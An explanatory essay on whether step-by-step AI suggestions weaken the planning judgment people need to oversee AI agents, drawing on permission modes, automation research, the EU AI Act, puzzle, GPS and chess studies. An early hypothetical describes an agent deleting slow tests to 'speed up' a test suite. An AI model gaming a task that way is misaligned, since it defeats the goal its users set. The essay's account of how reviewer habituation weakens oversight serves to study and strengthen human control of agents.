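# Do step-by-step AI suggestions weaken the judgment people need to oversee AI agents?

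## What the worry is, and what overseeing an agent requires

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, with little human input between steps. People oversee an agent by approving its actions, watching it work, checking its results, and correcting or stopping it. Suppose a programmer has told an agent to move a customer database to a new server. The agent may show a single command that deletes an old backup to free disk space, and ask the programmer to approve or reject it. Or it may list every step of the move, including that deletion, and ask for approval of the whole plan. The programmer needs to know what the command does to judge it, but judging the plan requires working out what state the data will be in after each step, what would be left to restore from if the copying failed, and whether there was a better way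 to free disk space.

Many AI tools give people a lot of practice accepting single steps and very little judging plans. The worry is that years of this will weaken their ability to judge plans, just as more people start supervising agents.

### From autocomplete to permission prompts

A suggestion interface is a tool that proposes the next step of a task and lets the person accept, change or reject it. The most familiar example is autocomplete, which offers the rest of a sentence or a line of code that the person can accept with one keystroke. Other examples are a navigation app that announces the next turn and a chess program that shows the best next move. A permission prompt, which is a request for a person to approve one action of an agent before it runs, is both a suggestion interface and a means of oversight.

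Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several modes for Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it can read files, but the software blocks edits until the user approves a plan. This is plan review, in which a person checks an agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

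From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans start in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). People working in auto mode do less of the step-by-step accepting that supposedly weakens judgment. But the decisions left to them are mostly about what to ask for, whether a plan is sound and whether the finished work is any good, and weakened judgment would matter most in those decisions.

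### What judging a plan takes

Long-horizon judgment is the ability to compare whole plans, foresee their later consequences and notice when a sequence of steps is going wrong.

- *Looking ahead* means following a plan forward to see what each step leaves for the next one to work with.
- *Comparing alternatives* means setting a second plan against the one on the screen. Usually the person has to think of the second plan unaided, since the agent has shown only one.
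- *Forecasting consequences* reaches beyond the listed steps, to effects that appear nowhere in the plan.
- *Noticing drift from the goal* happens while the work is under way. An agent with instructions to speed up a set of software tests might, forty actions in, be deleting the slow tests, though each edit followed sensibly enough from the one before.

In the database job, the plan with the better-looking first step can turn out worse. Each step here has a value in arbitrary units of benefit. In plan A, the programmer deletes the old backup, which frees space at once and looks worth 5, then copies the data (4) and switches the application to the new server (3). In plan B, the programmer instead compresses old log files, which is slower and looks worth only 2, then copies the data (3) and switches over (4). If the copying damages some records, the programmer can restore them from the backup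 under plan B, but under plan A they are lost, which subtracts 20. Plan A then totals 5 + 4 + 3 − 20 = −8, and plan B totals 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Someone who compares only the next steps would pick A and end up 17 units worse off.

A person who reads all three steps and takes each at face value also picks plan A, because its face values add up to 12 and plan B's add up to 9. To notice the possible loss of 20, the person has to consider how the deletion affects the risk of the copying. Plan B can be the better choice even when the copying will probably go well. If damage has probability *p*, plan A is worth 12 − 20*p* on average, which is less than plan B's 9 when *p* exceeds 0.15.

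Even a more careful reviewer would not have known whether to stop the deletion if they judged each command alone. Deleting an old backup is harmless if nothing afterwards touches the data, but ruinous if a risky copy comes next. The command is identical in both cases, so the reviewer must give it the same verdict, which will be wrong in one of them. The order of steps creates the same problem. "Copy, check, delete the backup" and "delete the backup, copy, check" contain the same three steps, so a reviewer who approves every step of the safe sequence must also approve every step of the dangerous one. A rule against all deletions would block both sequences.

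(Real reviewers are rarely this blinkered. Someone who has followed a session from the start brings its context to each prompt. But then it is long-horizon judgment that catches the fault, and the prompt is merely the occasion for using it.)

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give a similar list of demands in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They say that a person who approves an agent's actions has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes and track the multi-step plan, while keeping in mind the agent's goals, current state and past actions. They add that agents produce reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. They don't list comparing alternatives separately, and that may well be the ability people practice least when a display shows only one option.

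### From control rooms to coding agents

The worry is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants where automatic control had taken over the routine running of a process. The human operator still had to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. The central irony is that these jobs require a skilled operator, but automation removes the work that makes operators skilled.

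Bainbridge gave two reasons for this, which correspond to two harms that are easily confused. The first harm is skill loss, a decline in an ability a person once had. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, so experienced operators who only watch will get worse. The second is missed learning, which occurs when a person fails to acquire an ability because an aid did the work that would have taught it. A newcomer can't become skilled just by watching, because knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

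Other parts of the argument concern obstacles that would hinder even a fully skilled person. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation, and a programmer who returns to an agent after an hour of unattended work is in much the same position. Bainbridge also described monitoring as "an impossible task", because companies install automatic control to make better decisions than the operator and then rely on the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

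Most of Bainbridge's paper is about machines that run a process by themselves, so it applies better to agents than to suggestion interfaces. Only a short passage deals with computers that give advice. In it, Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who works out the sequence of actions, and gets no practice in being "intelligent". This is very close to the worry here, but Bainbridge offered no experiment to support it. The paper does cite a study of pilots' planning, which had mixed results. Pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They reported planning more in emergencies aboard the aircraft, which the researchers attributed to the autopilot freeing the pilots to think about other things. So help with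 the immediate step can either reduce planning or increase it.

Four decades later, Anthropic (2025) found the same irony among its own engineers and called it the "paradox of supervision": using its Claude models well requires supervision, which requires the coding skills that may weaken from overuse of Claude. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August of that year. Over those six months, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per session, and the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

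The interviews give some idea of how people might lose these skills. One engineer said that debugging a hard problem by hand involves hours of reading documents and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but that this reading builds a picture of how the whole system works. When Claude goes straight to the fault, the person builds less of that picture. Another engineer worried about losing skills mainly because it could make using AI less safe, and much less because it could make working without AI harder. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something clever and dangerous, as a talented junior colleague might, and that only someone with experience would have recognized the problem.

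Others on the staff disagreed. One accepted that the skills were fading but expected them to come back if they were needed. Another rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that programming will some day return to what it was. Many said they kept the high-level thinking and design for themselves and handed over the rest. If that is typical, the tools take away practice in writing code but leave practice in planning intact, or perhaps increase it. But this division of work was already changing, as design and planning grew from 1.0% to 9.9% of Claude Code use between February and August.

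None of this measures anyone's skill. The participants worked for the company whose product they were describing, their answers were not anonymous, and the people most eager to talk about Claude were probably the most likely to respond. Anthropic established that expert users take the worry seriously and are divided about it. The models the participants used, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old. Exposure has also grown, and Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

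Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorize as its plan unfolds. This is a fair point about how hard oversight is, but it also weakens one version of the worry. If accepting a line from autocomplete is so unlike supervising an agent, it is less obvious that habits formed with autocomplete would do much harm to supervision.

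### What European law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of what the Act calls high-risk systems. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
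- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers, the organizations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

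These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, says they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The National Law Review noted that the date for stand-alone systems had been 2 August 2026. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that writes ordinary business software is not high-risk merely because it is an agent.

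Several items on the Article 14 list depend on long-horizon judgment. To spot an anomaly in the fortieth step of a plan, an overseer needs some idea of where the plan should be by then, and the quality of a decision to override depends on the forecast behind it. The article lists automation bias as a hazard but doesn't mention the possibility that an overseer who was competent on the first day will be less so after three years of use. Article 26 might cover that case if read strictly to require the necessary competence for as long as people do the job, but it sets no test of whether they still have it.

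*The oversight paradox*, an essay the World Economic Forum published in July 2026, proposes testing whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This would measure unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task after the aid has been taken away. That is worth measuring, but the test treats doing a job and overseeing it as the same ability, and whether they are the same is part of what needs to be found out.

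### The chain from suggestions to weaker oversight

Put in full, the worry is a chain of four claims.

1. Suggestions reduce planning during the task. People let the tool decide what comes next and stop thinking past it. This is a form of cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself.
2. Less planning leads to missed learning in beginners, or to skill loss in people who could once plan well.
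3. The lost skill is one that oversight needs.
4. Oversight then gets worse: people approve bad plans, or fail to stop agents that have gone off course, more often than they otherwise would.

Each claim could fail while the others hold. The pilots who planned more under autopilot in an emergency are a counterexample to the first. The second fails if people who plan less for an afternoon plan as well as ever the next morning, or if they get enough practice elsewhere. The third could fail because judging a plan is a different activity from producing one, and many editors could not have written the books they improve. The fourth could fail because a second reader or an automatic check may catch what the first reader misses, and a better agent makes fewer mistakes.

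Good evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for all four together. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24%. In the most common kind of experiment, researchers take an aid away and measure what people can do without it. This provides evidence about the second claim but doesn't settle the third or fourth.

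Oversight can also fail without the chain. Habituation, or paying less attention to a request as it is repeated, can happen without any loss of ability. A programmer who has approved sixty harmless commands may approve the sixty-first without reading it, yet still be able to explain a minute later what was wrong with it. Much of what people observe about permission prompts looks like habituation. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of judgment (though most of the single actions were probably harmless). In the company's test with paid programmers, those who met a dangerous command late in a session caught it much less often than those who met one early, and skills don't decay that quickly.

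Automation bias concerns how much weight a person gives to a machine's advice. A reviewer can be alert, know the subject well, and still defer. Unlike habituation and automation bias, skill loss and missed learning should persist after a rest and show up in work without the aid. Researchers cannot tell which of these is at work if they only observe people approving requests while more keep coming. The difference matters in practice because cutting the number of prompts may cure habituation but does nothing for a reviewer who can no longer tell one plan from another.

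## Planning and overview when an interface shows the next step

The argument that step-by-step suggestions weaken oversight starts with the claim that people plan less while a tool is showing them what to do next. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim for decades, first with computer puzzles and later with satellite navigation (GPS). The puzzle experiments control what people see, but they are small and the help they offer is unusual. GPS is much more like an everyday suggestion interface, but researchers have mostly studied people who chose how much to use it.

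### A puzzle with and without guidance

In the puzzle Balls and Boxes, a person moves blue and yellow balls from one side of the screen to the other in a dish that carries only two or three at a time and can't travel empty. Blue balls may never outnumber yellow ones in the dish or in the boxes at either side, unless there are no yellow balls there. This is the river-crossing puzzle about missionaries and cannibals without the story, so people can't use the story to guess the rules.

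Looking one move ahead works badly here. With three balls of each colour and a dish that holds two, the shortest solution takes 11 trips. After the fifth trip, four of the six balls are across, and the sixth trip must carry one of each colour back. This seems to undo progress if you only count the balls that are across. But the only other legal sixth trip reverses the fifth, so a person who can see which trips are legal can find the right one by elimination, without understanding why it works.

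Van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2005), in *The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving*, compared two versions of the interface in an experiment with 32 students. The guided version greyed out the buttons for illegal moves. In the unguided version, every button looked the same, and clicking an illegal move did nothing. The researchers did not tell the students the rules. For each version, they asked eight students to finish as fast as possible and not to worry about mistakes, and another eight to think hard, plan carefully and use few moves. Each student solved seven puzzles, starting with three balls of each colour and ending with five.

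The students took equally long and solved equally many puzzles with either interface. Afterwards they answered three questions about the crucial rules. Those who had used the unguided version got 1.95 right on average, compared with 1.0 for those who had used the guided version. The guided version's greyed-out buttons revealed more about the rules, since they marked illegal moves before anyone tried them. The guided students still learned less, presumably because they never needed to know why a button was grey.

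The instruction to plan changed behaviour only in the unguided version. On the three-ball puzzles, unguided students told to plan tried about 82 illegal moves on average, compared with 164 for those in a hurry. The unguided students told to plan also strayed less from the shortest path than guided students given the same instruction. Guided students made about the same number of extra moves with either instruction.

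This is only thin evidence that people who rely on an interface ignore a request to think ahead, which would be worrying if it held up. The differences had disappeared by the time the students reached the larger puzzles, and the overall test of whether the instruction mattered more in one version than in the other just missed significance (p = 0.08). Van Nimwegen and colleagues report p = 0.03 for the unguided students' response to the instruction, but that value is one-tailed, and a two-tailed test gives about 0.07.

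The instruction also had no effect on how well the students knew the rules afterwards. So those who planned more did not learn more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that planning less made students learn less. The guided version may have reduced both planning and learning without one causing the other.

*Can more help be worse?* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2004) reports a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with 30 students, even though all of them could look up the rules by clicking a tab. Afterwards, all 15 unguided students could identify the crucial rule, but only 60% of the guided students could. The students also saw seven pictures of half-finished puzzles and had to say whether certain moves led towards the solution, and why. The unguided students averaged 6.2 out of 7 and the guided students 5.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.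 This second test is closer to long-horizon judgment than reciting a rule is, and guidance did little or no harm to students' performance on it.

Eight months later, seven students from each group came back. The unguided students took 432 seconds on average to solve the puzzle again, and the guided students took 778. After solving it once, the two groups performed equally well. They then tried the original missionaries and cannibals puzzle, with the direction of travel reversed. In eight minutes the unguided students solved it 4.14 times on average and the guided students 1.43 times. Individual times varied enormously, and with so few people the difference in solving time was not significant on a two-tailed test (p is about 0.1), but the difference on the new puzzle was (p is about 0.04). An effect lasting eight months after a single session is surprising, and it would need to be replicated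 with more people before one could rely on it.

### Scheduling a conference

The clearest evidence about planning came from a more realistic task. In *Performance in a planning task*, Van Nimwegen and Burgos asked 43 people to schedule conference speakers in three rooms. Each speaker needed one or two hours, a room of a certain size and, in some cases, a projector. In the guided version, clicking on a speaker highlighted in green the slots that met that speaker's needs. A green slot could still be a bad choice, because it might be the only one that suited a speaker who had yet to be scheduled.

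People with the highlighting thought for 15.3 seconds before their first move, compared with 19.8 seconds for people without it. This might only be because the software saved them the work of checking room sizes. That is a less convincing explanation for why they also made more unnecessary moves, 4.27 on average compared with 2.46. Everyone found a valid schedule in the end, and total times did not differ significantly, so any time the highlighting saved at the start was spent on unnecessary moves. Participants also completed a questionnaire on how much they enjoy hard thinking, but their scores made no difference to how they worked.

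(People with the highlighting also picked up speakers and put them back more often, 2.05 times against 0.46, which van Nimwegen and Burgos take as a sign of acting before thinking. It could equally be a way of looking, since clicking on a speaker was how one made the slots light up.)

### Planning when mistakes are cheap

One explanation for these findings is that people plan when it saves time. Suppose thinking ahead takes *t* seconds and prevents a wrong move with probability *q*, and a wrong move takes *c* seconds to correct. Thinking ahead saves time on average only if *qc* is greater than *t*. If five seconds of thought prevents a mistake half the time, it saves time only when a mistake takes more than ten seconds to correct. When undoing a move takes one click, trying moves is quicker than planning them.

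O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, tested this idea in three experiments by making moves slower. In the first, which used a puzzle with sliding and jumping pieces, only the undo command was slowed. People planned more when the software imposed a delay on each move, and more still when errors took longer to recover from. *The influence of goal state access cost on planning* describes a related experiment, in which 36 people rearranged blocks to match a target pattern. Some of them had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds each time they wanted to see the target. They thought for longer before their first move and made more moves per look than the others. The same happened with a puzzle that required more complicated planning.

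These results support the first claim in the chain but make it less alarming. People who plan less because mistakes are easy to fix have not lost the ability to plan, and in these experiments a small change to the interface was enough to bring the planning back. Planning less becomes a problem when a step takes little effort but can have serious consequences. A programmer can approve the deletion of an old backup with one keystroke, without any indication of how serious losing the data would be. Trying things to see what happens is sensible in a text editor with an undo button, but it would be a bad habit when approving deletions like this.

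### When a display helps

Other researchers found that putting information on the screen helps. As van Nimwegen and colleagues recount, Zhang and Norman (1994) found that a problem became easier as the display showed more of it, because people had less to keep in mind. Larkin (1989) found that showing people everything they had done so far helped them resume work after an interruption.

These findings conflict with the Utrecht experiments less than they seem to. Zhang and Norman studied how hard a problem is while people solve it, whereas the guidance in the puzzle mainly reduced what people knew afterwards. The findings still conflict on ease, since greying out the illegal moves did not make Balls and Boxes any quicker. But an experiment with 16 students per interface will miss a difference of 0.7 standard deviations about half the time, and smaller differences more often, so the 2005 experiment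 could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the earlier experiment, nearly everyone had mastered the puzzle after four attempts anyway. Larkin's finding matters for anyone who returns to an agent after an hour away. A display that shows the whole course of the work, which is quite different from one that shows the next permitted move, probably supports planning.

The biggest limit on the puzzle evidence is that the guidance showed which moves were legal but not which were good, so it was not strictly a suggestion interface. A tool that recommends a move takes over more of the thinking, so it might reduce planning further. It might also teach people something by showing them good moves, which a trial with chess players tested more directly.

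### Knowing the way and knowing the layout

A navigation app recommends the next step, usually a good one. A driver who follows it can learn two things. One is the route, meaning what to do in what order, such as turning left at the church and right at the second lights. The other is the layout, meaning where places lie in relation to one another, which psychologists call a cognitive map. If roadworks close the street by the church, a driver who knows the layout can work out a detour, but one who knows only the route is stuck.

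*Smartphones and Cognition*, a review by Wilmer, Sherman and Chein (2017), describes an experiment in which Burnett and Lee had experienced drivers navigate a simulated town. Half of the drivers studied a map for as long as they liked and then drove to a destination by the most direct route they could. The other half saw the map for 20 seconds and then followed spoken turn-by-turn directions. Afterwards, the drivers who had followed spoken directions recognized fewer scenes from their trip, were worse at putting them in order, and drew simpler and more fragmented maps of the route.

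Burnett and Lee compared drivers who studied a map of the town for as long as they wanted and then drove from memory with drivers who followed guidance after almost no preparation. Studying the map would by itself teach people a good deal about the town's layout, so the comparison does not establish that following directions stops people from learning where they are. It is still a realistic comparison, because few people study a map when they expect a voice to tell them where to turn. Wilmer and colleagues do not say whether the researchers assigned drivers to the two groups at random.

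An experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) on real streets has a similar weakness. People who walked six routes with GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and at drawing the route than people who walked without an aid. But the unaided group had already walked each route once, following an experimenter.

In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies of this kind and pooled results from 18 of them. They expressed each result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is negative when people who use GPS more do worse.

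| Outcome | What researchers measured | Pooled correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the surroundings | Pointing to places out of sight, drawing maps, estimating distances | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Sense of direction | People's ratings of themselves | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | Errors, time and distance on the way to a destination | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The two negative correlations are small. A correlation of −0.18 means that GPS use is associated with about 3% of the variation in people's knowledge of their surroundings.

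In eight of the nine wayfinding experiments under review, people used GPS during the test, so these experiments mostly measured how well people find their way with help. Six of the eight found that GPS users did better. The wayfinding result therefore doesn't show that GPS leaves people's own ability to find their way intact. Miola and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how people plan routes and make decisions after the device is gone, which is the concern here. The interval for the result is also wide enough to include a considerable benefit or a considerable harm.

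The studies behind the first row of the table also disagree. In six experiments, researchers gave some people GPS and others a map, directions or nothing, and then tested what they knew about the area. GPS users did worse in two experiments, better in two and about the same in two. In one of the two favourable experiments, people could still use the device during the test, and in the other, GPS users did better on only one of several measures, so the overall result is probably somewhat against GPS. The other five studies compared people who used GPS more with people who used it less, and all five found that heavier users knew less. These studies are probably more consistently negative than the experiments partly because people who get lost easily choose to use GPS more.

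Miola and colleagues judged that more than two thirds of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, and only seven of the 11 experiments reported assigning people at random.

### Whether GPS use weakens the ability itself

Someone who learns little about a town while following GPS directions may still be fully able to learn the next town unaided. To show skill loss, researchers have to test people without GPS in a new place and find that long-term GPS use has made them worse at learning it.

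Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, came closest to doing this. They tested 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal. In one test, 12 paths led away from a central platform in a virtual landscape. People saw two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which led to a hidden object. They could remember either a turn ("left when I see the pyramids") or where the path lay among the landmarks. The researchers then paired each path with its neighbour on the other side. The objects had not moved, but a person who had memorized turns would now go the wrong way.

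People who had used GPS for more hours did slightly worse after this switch (a correlation of −0.22). They also noticed fewer landmarks in a second maze (−0.26) and drew poorer maps of it (−0.22). In total, Dahmani and Bohbot report 33 correlations between three measures of GPS habits and 11 measures of navigation. Nine were significant in one-tailed tests, and all nine linked stronger GPS habits to worse navigation.

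About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second trial after the switch (correlation −0.68) and in drawing maps (−0.52), but there was no relationship on the first trial after the switch (0.05). The researchers had not planned this follow-up, and with only 13 people, the true correlation behind the −0.68 could be anywhere from slight to very strong (their interval is −0.91 to −0.10).

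Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline. If poor navigators were using GPS to compensate, heavy users should rate their own sense of direction as poor, and in this sample they did not (the correlation was 0.07). But this argument assumes that people know how well they navigate. In the same study, self-ratings had no relationship with performance in the second maze, and people who rated themselves highly did worse on the second trial after the switch in the first maze. So a person could be bad at learning layouts, use GPS a lot for that reason, and still report a good sense of direction. The three-year comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because it tracks changes within the same people and adjusts for where they started, but it includes only the 13 people who were followed up.

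Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, asked whether it matters what people use GPS for. They surveyed 249 people about four uses: turn-by-turn directions, looking over a whole route before setting out, estimating time and traffic, and finding somewhere to stop. People who rated their sense of direction as poor used turn-by-turn directions more (−0.46). The link between sense of direction and looking over the whole route was significantly weaker (−0.19).

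That fits the idea that step-by-step help is the harmful kind, but it fits equally well if people who get lost want to hear every turn. To go beyond self-ratings, Topete and colleagues had 61 of the 249 learn a virtual campus, point to buildings they couldn't see and place the buildings on a blank map. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (correlation −0.34). The correlation with turn-by-turn use was −0.23, which was not significant, and the correlation with looking over routes was almost exactly zero. This is the right comparison, but 61 people are too few to tell −0.23 from zero. The researchers say they can't determine the direction of causation, which may run both ways.

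They also found that people used GPS selectively, relying on it less in places they knew and using it most often for time and traffic information, which a mental map can't provide.

A larger study found no link between GPS use and navigation ability. Dolan (2024) reports in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, an article for the news site PsyPost, that Emre Yavuz and colleagues tested 822 people with a game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to a series of targets. Heavy GPS users did as well as light ones. Yavuz said that if GPS use were bad for navigation, the people who use it most should be the worst navigators. This is a fair challenge to the earlier correlations, but the game tests whether people can plan from a map and remember the plan, while the earlier tests measured whether people learn a layout from what they see along the way. GPS use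 may weaken only the second ability.

An experiment that randomly assigned people to months with or without turn-by-turn directions, then tested them without any, would settle the matter. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment, without random assignment, in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. Seventeen people wore glasses with built-in GPS for about three months, while 16 others got around on foot without GPS. When both groups then navigated a virtual city from memory, the researchers found no effect on how directly they travelled or how accurately they pointed. But the glasses group consisted of people who had been willing to wear them, and they used the GPS for only 33 hours on average, about a month of driving for someone with a long commute. The results make a rapid loss of ability unlikely but provide little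 evidence about the effects of years of use.

### Arriving without an overview

In both bodies of evidence, good results can hide gaps in what people learned. The best example is an experiment by Münzer and colleagues (2012), included in the review by Miola and colleagues. People with turn-by-turn guidance made fewer mistakes on the way than people with a map or a compass, but they learned less about the layout. Similarly, the guided students in Utrecht solved their puzzles on time but then couldn't state the rule.

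Brain imaging suggests that people who follow directions are not also planning the route themselves. Dahmani and Bohbot describe a study in which people moved through a filmed city, either choosing their own way or following instructions at each junction. The hippocampus, a brain region people need to build cognitive maps, was less active when they followed instructions. Its activity rose and fell with the demands of the route only when they chose their own way.

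People may need to do only a little more to keep an overview. According to Wilmer and colleagues, people learn more about an area if they can request their position from a navigation system, or if they have to rotate its map in their heads.

The distinction between knowing one place and being able to learn places may matter less for oversight than it does for psychology. A programmer who has accepted a tool's suggestions for months may be as capable as ever of understanding a software system, but still not understand the one they have been working on. If an agent then proposes a plan for changing that system, the programmer doesn't know it well enough to judge the plan. This harm could arise without any loss of skill, so it could occur even if the second claim in the chain were false. It would also be easier to repair than lost skill, because the programmer could study the system, provided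 they realized that they didn't know it.

Dahmani and Bohbot mention a case where the difference can be fatal. Inuit travellers in northern Canada traditionally find their way by the wind, the stars and the patterns of snowdrifts. A GPS device gives them the most direct route, which is rarely the best one in those conditions because the device doesn't account for safety. A traveller who can read the snow can see the danger and go round it.

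## Learning strategy with move-by-move help

Board games are a convenient place to find out whether recommended moves teach people to plan, which the Utrecht puzzles couldn't show. Chess and Go programs now play far better than any person, so researchers can use them to score a move by how much it changes the player's chance of winning. That chance depends on what can happen many moves later, so nobody scores well for long by thinking only about the next move. (The score isn't a pure measure of looking ahead, because strong players also recognize patterns they have seen before.)

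### Twelve weeks with a help button

The most direct test is in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025). Chess-club students trained for 12 weeks on an online platform, alongside their usual lessons with a coach. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the students played against a chess program set to their level. At certain critical positions, the platform alerted them that there was a best move to find but didn't reveal it. After they moved, the platform confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and why it mattered.

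Everyone had these alerts and explanations. The researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups, and one group also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. Glessmer, in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that the 216 students all had at least a year of training and about half were 18 or younger. The students earned $10 for taking part and bonuses of up to $150.

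The students with the button improved their unassisted performance by 30% and those without it by 64%, according to *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge. The platform had test games, separate from the training games, and quizzes in which students compared positions and answered questions about chess. The team's summaries give the gains only as percentages, so it is hard to say how much stronger a player either group became, but the students without the button clearly learned more. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers tested the students again some weeks after the training.

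Students with the button played the training games better at first, and the others only gradually caught up, so a coach who watched only those games would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the button.

Students used the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, or once every three or four moves. They knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers that using the button "won't win me games against humans later on". When the researchers asked students with the button which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% picked no tips at all, making it the most popular answer. Many of Anthropic's engineers said they kept the high-level thinking for themselves, and they may well do so, but the chess students' experience is a reason not to rely on such intentions.

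Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training less rewarding. Less practice probably explains part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would have cut a gain of 64% to about 49%, which accounts for less than half of the 34-point gap. Early games probably teach more than later ones, so lost practice probably explains even less.

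The rest seems to come from requests for help with problems that were hard but feasible. Students who asked for moves in such positions learned less, whereas requests in very easy or far too difficult positions made little difference. This makes sense if people learn by struggling with problems they can eventually solve. But the students decided when to press the button, so the requests weren't randomly assigned. Those who asked for a move they could have found themselves may also have put less effort into everything else.

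Advanced players came to over-rely on the button just as beginners did. More motivated students, judging by the hours a week they had spent on chess before the trial, also learned less with the button than without it, but their loss was considerably smaller.

The trial compared two ways of giving AI tips and had no randomly assigned group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the 64% was due to the alerts and how much to 12 weeks of practice. Glessmer reports that the researchers also looked at students with no access to the platform, who improved less than students on the platform, with or without the button. But people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training would probably improve more than their clubmates anyway. The students with the button still finished the trial stronger than they started, so the trial is good evidence that they missed out on learning but no evidence that they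 lost skill.

Students also had to press the button to get a move, whereas most suggestion interfaces, such as autocomplete, show suggestions unasked. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when help was easier to get. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone, though this may be partly because people who find puzzles hard ask for more help. If easy access to help does displace practice, a tool that offers suggestions unasked could displace more of it than the button did.

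### What a revealed move does to the next ones

Revealing moves can also cause trouble within a single game. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games the software revealed the best move at critical moments, in some it only flagged those moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

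When the software revealed a move, players made a better move immediately, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Flags improved the immediate move by less, but they also improved later play. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move from a flag alone, while weaker players got less, presumably because they were less able to find the right move even when they knew there was something to find. This difference would matter for any agent tool that used flags to direct a reviewer's attention.

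Players don't lose a skill in the middle of a game, so something else must explain the mistakes. Poulidis and colleagues think the revealed moves interrupted the players' train of thought and reduced their effort. Or the moves may have led to positions the players couldn't handle, because a chess program picks the best move for someone who will follow it up as well as the program would.

Suppose move A wins by force if the player finds a difficult move three turns later, and loses otherwise. Move B leads to a draw with perfect play. The program recommends A. But a player who finds the difficult move 40% of the time will average 0.4 points with A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If the same player, against an opponent of similar strength, wins half the games that follow move B and draws the rest, the player will average 0.75 points with B.

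Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues tested this second explanation in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026). They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating would continue, and used it to find the move with the best expected result for that player. Twenty players then played 600 games from positions in which the software had already made one move. That move was the model's choice, the choice of the chess program Stockfish, or a typical human move. Players rated below 2000, which is strong club level, did significantly better after the model's choice than after Stockfish's. Stronger players did equally well with both. Everyone started from a position they had not created, so an interrupted train of thought can't explain the difference.

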